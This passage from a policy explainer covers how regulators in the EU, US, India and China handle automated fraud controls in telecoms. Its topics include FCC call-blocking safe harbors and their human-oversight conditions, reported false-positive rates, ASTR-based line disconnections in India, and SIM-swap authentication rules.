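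The other covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. This matters when an operator screens new customers. Checking whether an applicant is using a stolen identity is fraud detection, but predicting whether an honest applicant can afford the monthly bill is a creditworthiness assessment. Many operators want to know both, and could combine them in a single score for "risk of non-payment". Calling such a system fraud detection would not necessarily bring it within the exception, and it is unclear whether every subscription fraud counts as "financial" fraud.

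The list also includes some AI systems that the police, or others acting on their behalf, use to profile people in criminal investigations. A telecom operator that does such profiling for the police might therefore have duties that it would not have when protecting its own customers.

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on changes to the AI Act in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that these affect the obligations for high-risk systems. Operators that use a combined fraud and credit score should check which duties apply and from when. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies even if a system is not high-risk under the AI Act.

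## Telecom rules that allow blocking without case-by-case approval

Article 22 and its British replacement apply to decisions about people, while telecom regulators have mostly written rules about calls and phone numbers. These rules often allow or even require operators to block automatically. The United States expects operators to supervise their blocking and correct mistakes, but does not require a person to approve each block. In India, the telecom department uses software to flag whole lines, and operators disconnect subscribers who then fail to prove their identity.

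### Numbers that should never place a call

US operators block any call that appears to come from a number on a do-not-originate list. The list includes numbers that are invalid, unallocated or unused, and numbers that only receive calls, such as a bank's line for incoming customer calls. If a call appears to come from one of these inbound-only numbers, the caller is almost certainly an impostor.

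The FCC first allowed this in 2017, without requiring the recipient's consent. At the same time, it prohibited operators from blocking 911 calls and encouraged them to set up a simple way to fix mistakes. It has since made the blocking compulsory. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) extended the duty to every US provider that carries a call, and the FCC's *Effective Date for Rule Requiring All Providers to Block* (2025) set a start date of 15 December 2025. Mobile operators have a similar duty for texts.

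The FCC decided against a single national list because an unused number can go into service at any time, and there was no standard way to update every operator's list at once. Some operators also have old equipment that can hold only a limited number of entries. A call often passes through several networks, so one operator may stop a call that another operator's shorter list missed.

No employee reviews these calls before the software blocks them, so mistakes are most likely to come from an outdated list. If an operator assigns an unused number to a new clinic but forgets to remove it from the list, the clinic's calls will fail. The clinic may not find out why, because the FCC requires immediate notice only when an operator blocks a call based on analytics.

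### Blocking based on "reasonable analytics"

Many scam calls come from numbers that could be genuine, so operators also look for suspicious patterns. The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) let them block by default calls that fit these patterns, as long as customers knew about the blocking and could opt out.

A year later, the FCC (2020) added a safe harbor that protects operators from liability for mistaken blocks if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that their software must consider caller ID authentication where available. In the main authentication system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's operator attaches a digital signature showing how far it can vouch for the number.

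The FCC let operators choose which analytics to use. The law firm DWT (2020) lists some signs they may use, including a burst of calls, a short average call length and many complaints about one line. Honest callers can produce the same signs. A school closing for snow may call hundreds of parents within minutes, and each call may last only a few seconds.

In December 2020 the FCC created another safe harbor, for blocking calls across a whole network without offering customers an opt-out. It covers only calls that are highly likely to be illegal, according to the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2021). An operator could not use it to block a debt collector's lawful but unwanted calls, though the earlier safe harbor allowed blocking them for customers who had not opted out.

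The table compares the three kinds of blocking, using the rule text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Kind of blocking | What the operator blocks | Can the recipient opt out? | What the rule requires of the operator | Required or optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-not-originate list | Calls that appear to come from a listed number | No | Keep a reasonable list | Required |
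| Analytics with an opt-out | Calls that are probably unwanted | Yes | Explain the blocking and offer a way to correct mistakes | Optional |
| Network-level analytics | Call patterns that are highly likely to be illegal | No | Provide human oversight and check each pattern before blocking it | Optional |

### What human oversight means for call blocking

To qualify for the network-level safe harbor, an operator must have enough human oversight and network monitoring to ensure that it blocks only calls that are highly likely to be illegal. Before it starts blocking a pattern of calls, it must also have a process for deciding whether the pattern meets that standard.

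For this process, the FCC suggests steps such as ringing the suspicious number, checking complaints about it and contacting the operator that serves the caller. It recommends combining methods, because some honest callers would fail a single test. For example, a number that sends emergency alerts may not accept incoming calls. The FCC also expects operators to be able to show that they followed an appropriate process if it asks about a particular block.

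The operator checks the pattern once, and its software can then block thousands of matching calls. This is programme oversight, much like the standing approvals described earlier. The rule does not explicitly require a person to decide on each pattern. Software could arguably do the checking under human supervision, though the operator would have to defend that arrangement if the FCC questioned it.

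AT&T did more than the later rule would require. Commsrisk's *Plenty of Call Blocking Apps, but Few Inter-Telco Calls Authenticated by STIR/SHAKEN* quotes a 2020 FCC report that describes how AT&T's fraud investigators investigated and called every number before the company blocked it across the network. AT&T estimated that it had blocked almost six billion calls this way since 2016, or more than three million a day. Nobody could approve that many calls one by one, but people can approve each number to be blocked. If each number accounted for 10,000 of those calls, the investigators would have had to check fewer than 400 numbers a day.

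The rule's conditions for analytics with an opt-out do not mention human oversight, but the FCC (2021) described oversight and monitoring as part of that safe harbor too. An operator would therefore be unwise to leave its software unsupervised.

An operator that hires another company to run its blocking is still responsible for meeting these duties, but not for a blocking app that the customer chose.

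### Telling callers and correcting mistakes

An operator that uses analytics to block a call must immediately send a code back to the network where the call began. The old code for internet-based networks, 603, carried the word "Decline" and gave the caller no explanation. The FCC required operators to replace it by 25 March 2026 with a new version, 603+, which carries the words "Network Blocked", the reason for the block and contact details for disputing it.

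A call centre can set up its equipment to read these details, but a small business may notice only that its calls fail. Older networks still use a different code with several meanings, so some callers won't get the full explanation.

Operators that block calls must publish a contact point where callers can complain for free. They must update the caller within 24 hours and resolve the dispute within a reasonable time. If a caller makes a credible complaint and the operator finds that it should not have blocked the calls, it must promptly stop blocking them. Under the network-level safe harbor, the operator must also stop as soon as it knows that the calls are probably lawful, though it can keep blocking while it investigates.

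The 24-hour rule guarantees an update but not a decision. A "reasonable time" could be too long for a pharmacy trying to reach patients about a faulty medicine.

Recipients can also ask for a list of calls to their number that the operator blocked in the previous 28 days. The operator must provide the list for free within three business days, but it only has to include calls stopped by blocking that customers can turn on or off. If the operator blocked a hospital's calls at network level, a patient waiting for them might not find them on the list.

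Operators must never use these rules to block a call to 911. They must also make all reasonable efforts to let through calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers, so that a dispatcher can call someone back.

The FCC chose not to require a way to correct misleading call labels such as "scam likely". A labeled call still rings, but many people won't answer it, so a misleading label can do much of the same harm as blocking the call.

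In 2025 the FCC also declined to add protections for lawful callers, because it thought the existing ones and the new code would be enough. It has since proposed that blocking software should consider whether a call comes from abroad, but that is not yet a rule.

A newer change to the rules on consent to automated calls leaves these blocking duties in place. Gayed (2026) reports in an investor newsletter, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect*, that the change took effect on 25 November 2026. It lets banks send certain fraud alerts to numbers they obtained from reliable sources, such as the number a customer called from. Operators' blocking software can still stop these alerts.

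### How often US call blocking is wrong

Credit unions' fraud warnings to customers can look like fraudulent calls. A US credit union association told the FCC that two operators had blocked over 100,000 of one credit union's calls between September and November 2019. It explained that many short calls from a toll-free number could trigger blocking, and that these warnings may follow the same pattern.

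The FCC's 2020 *Report on Call Blocking* collected very different error rates from blocking companies and callers. The analytics company TNS said 0.2% of the calls it had rated were false positives, based on customer feedback. Nomorobo, which makes a blocking service, reported a rate of 0.21% for landline calls in January 2020. AT&T put its own rate far below 1%. But ACA International, which represents debt collectors, cited a survey in which 21% of lawful calls were blocked.

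Both sides could be right. If debt collectors make 1% of all the calls that a company rates, and its software blocks 21% of these but no other lawful calls, its mistakes amount to 0.21% of all rated calls. The FCC also pointed out that recipients may have chosen some of the blocking in ACA's survey.

None of these figures gives the share of blocked calls that were lawful. If an operator blocks 5% of all calls, and wrongly blocked calls make up 0.2% of all calls, 4% of its blocks are mistakes. Customer feedback probably misses many of these mistakes, because people rarely complain about a call they never knew about.

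The FCC published a follow-up report in 2021. Operators and analytics companies again reported few false positives, according to Hutch Post (2021), but these are still the companies' own figures. The duty to give customers a list of their blocked calls helps them find mistakes, but it does not produce a national error rate.

### Why blocking a call differs from suspending a line

The US safe harbors mainly protect the operator that delivers a call to the recipient. The caller is often another operator's customer, and the block stops only calls to the blocking operator's network. If a supplier's operator in Ohio blocks the furniture importer's call, the importer can still call customers on other networks, receive calls and get login codes from its bank. If the importer's own operator suspended its line, the importer couldn't do any of these.

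The safe harbors cover blocking calls but do not mention suspending a customer's account. An operator that suspends a line by mistake cannot assume that the safe harbors apply.

The caller's own operator has a separate duty to know its customers and take effective measures to keep illegal calls off its network. If the FCC notifies the operator of illegal calls from a customer, the operator must stop them. The FCC suggests ending the relationship or limiting the customer's ability to make large numbers of calls. It does not expect the operator to need call blocking, because the operator can deal with the customer directly. The decision to cut off or restrict a customer, which is more severe than blocking calls, therefore falls to the company best placed to phone the customer first. The rule does not require the operator to phone first, and it does not set out an appeal against a suspension.

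Blocking every message from a number can come close to a suspension. When the FCC notifies mobile operators that a number has sent illegal texts, the operators may have to block all texts from it. They must stop if they learn that the number has a new holder, but they don't have to check. Someone who gets a reassigned number could therefore have their texts blocked. The FCC's notice must give a contact whom the subscriber can ask to lift the block.

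The process is much slower when the FCC wants to cut off a whole phone company. The FCC must first give the company at least 14 days to investigate and respond. If the response is inadequate, the FCC issues an initial order, gives the company at least another 14 days to reply, and then issues a final order. Companies that receive calls directly from the offender must start blocking all its traffic within 30 days of the final order. They can start blocking sooner under certain conditions, such as when the offender fails to deal with illegal traffic within 48 hours of an FCC notice.

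TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the FCC notified the provider Belthrough of suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and issued an initial order in February 2026. The agency found that Belthrough had not responded meaningfully and was still passing on calls that impersonated banks, internet providers and border officials. In March it ordered the companies directly downstream to stop accepting Belthrough's calls. Belthrough had about six months' warning, whereas software can block a single call instantly. The longer process makes sense because cutting off a phone company can also disconnect its honest customers.

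### India's disconnection of lines that fail re-verification

India's Department of Telecommunications uses ASTR, an AI facial recognition tool, to search for mobile lines that people obtained with false documents. The department sends the suspicious numbers to operators through a data-sharing platform. The operators ask the subscribers to verify their identity again and disconnect those who fail.

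These checks can also come from sources other than ASTR. The Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026), a circular dated 17 August, covers lines identified by the department, operators or law enforcement agencies. It also refers to an existing rule that an individual can generally hold at most nine mobile connections.

The subscriber therefore gets a chance to respond before disconnection, which is an important safeguard. But Indian subscribers have to prove their identity to keep the line, even if there is no evidence that they have defrauded anyone. The US network-level safe harbor instead puts the burden of proof on the operator, which must find evidence that calls are highly likely to be illegal before it blocks them.

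The best indication of ASTR's accuracy is an earlier count. Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections* reports a minister's statement that the department had identified about 8.1 million suspicious lines, of which operators had disconnected about 7.3 million. The other 800,000 had passed re-verification or were still waiting for a result. If all of them had passed, about 10% of ASTR's flags would have been mistakes that re-verification caught.

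Honest people can fail the check too, so the 90% of flagged subscribers who were disconnected may include some who were not fraudsters. The published totals do not show how many.

The totals for ASTR disconnections are also inconsistent. Storyboard18's *13.6 mn mobile nos disconnected based on citizens feedback* gave a total of 8.2 million in July 2025. The department reported more than 8.8 million in February 2026 and gave the same figure in July. But in October a minister put the total at over 8.2 million, according to Prokerala's *Govt disconnects over 82 lakh fraudulent mobile connections via ASTR* (2026). The minister may have used an old figure, since a running total should not fall.

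A separate programme relies on reports from the public. By 15 July 2026, it had led to 5.09 million disconnections based on 1.118 million reports, according to Free Press Journal. If each report concerned one number, nobody had reported nearly four million of the disconnected lines. The government says it uses the reports for analysis and does not act on individual submissions. This prevents a single malicious report from cutting off a line, but people can lose service because of patterns in complaints about others.

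Indians can also look up which lines are registered in their name and report any they do not recognise. These reports are stronger evidence of fraud because they come from the person named as the subscriber. Storyboard18 reports that 13.6 million unauthorised lines have been disconnected.

The government's July 2026 statement, as Free Press Journal reports it, does not give the number of lines disconnected by mistake, the number later restored, or the time subscribers had to respond. These figures would be better evidence of whether the programme works than the total number of disconnections, which includes those made by mistake.

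China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud also requires operators to re-verify suspicious subscribers, and lets them restrict or suspend the lines of those who fail. But whoever restricts the service must tell the subscriber the reason and how to appeal, and must lift the restriction at once if the appeal succeeds. These duties would help an honest subscriber who missed the request to re-verify. The law alone is not evidence of how often operators make mistakes or how quickly they decide appeals.

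### SIM swaps: when the customer's request is the danger

With SIM swaps, the danger is in carrying out a request from someone who claims to be the customer. If the operator does nothing, the number stays where it is. Requiring an employee to approve each swap would not add much protection, since employees in the Princeton tests moved the number in 39 of 50 attempts.

The FCC (2023) adopted rules that require mobile operators to use secure methods to authenticate a customer before moving their number to a new device or another operator. Operators must also notify the customer immediately whenever someone requests such a move. A text gives the victim a chance to object only if the operator sends it while the old SIM still works and waits long enough for them to read it, because a text sent after the move would go to the thief.

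According to LexBlog, operators must also train employees to recognise this fraud and must tell customers how to protect their accounts. Operators must give victims an easy way to report a swap, investigate promptly, and provide victims with documents about the fraud. A victim could use these documents to explain to a bank why someone else received its login codes.

The FCC postponed its rules on SIM swapping and port-out fraud, which were due to start in stages from January 2024. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) explains that operators would not have to comply with any of the rules until the White House budget office approved the parts that involve collecting information. The FCC expected approval no earlier than late November 2024. It said it would announce the effective date in the Federal Register, which operators should check before assuming that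 the rules are binding.

Strict authentication can also lock out honest customers, such as someone whose phone, bank card and identity documents were stolen together. If the operator keeps the number on the old SIM until the customer proves their identity in a shop, it should bar outgoing calls and stop login codes from reaching the stolen phone.

The FBI received 971 SIM-swap complaints in 2025, and T-Mobile claims a 99% reduction in successful attacks, but neither figure shows how many genuine customers were refused a new SIM. An operator could reduce both complaints and successful attacks by refusing more requests, so it should also record how many refused customers later prove who they are and how long they spend without their number.
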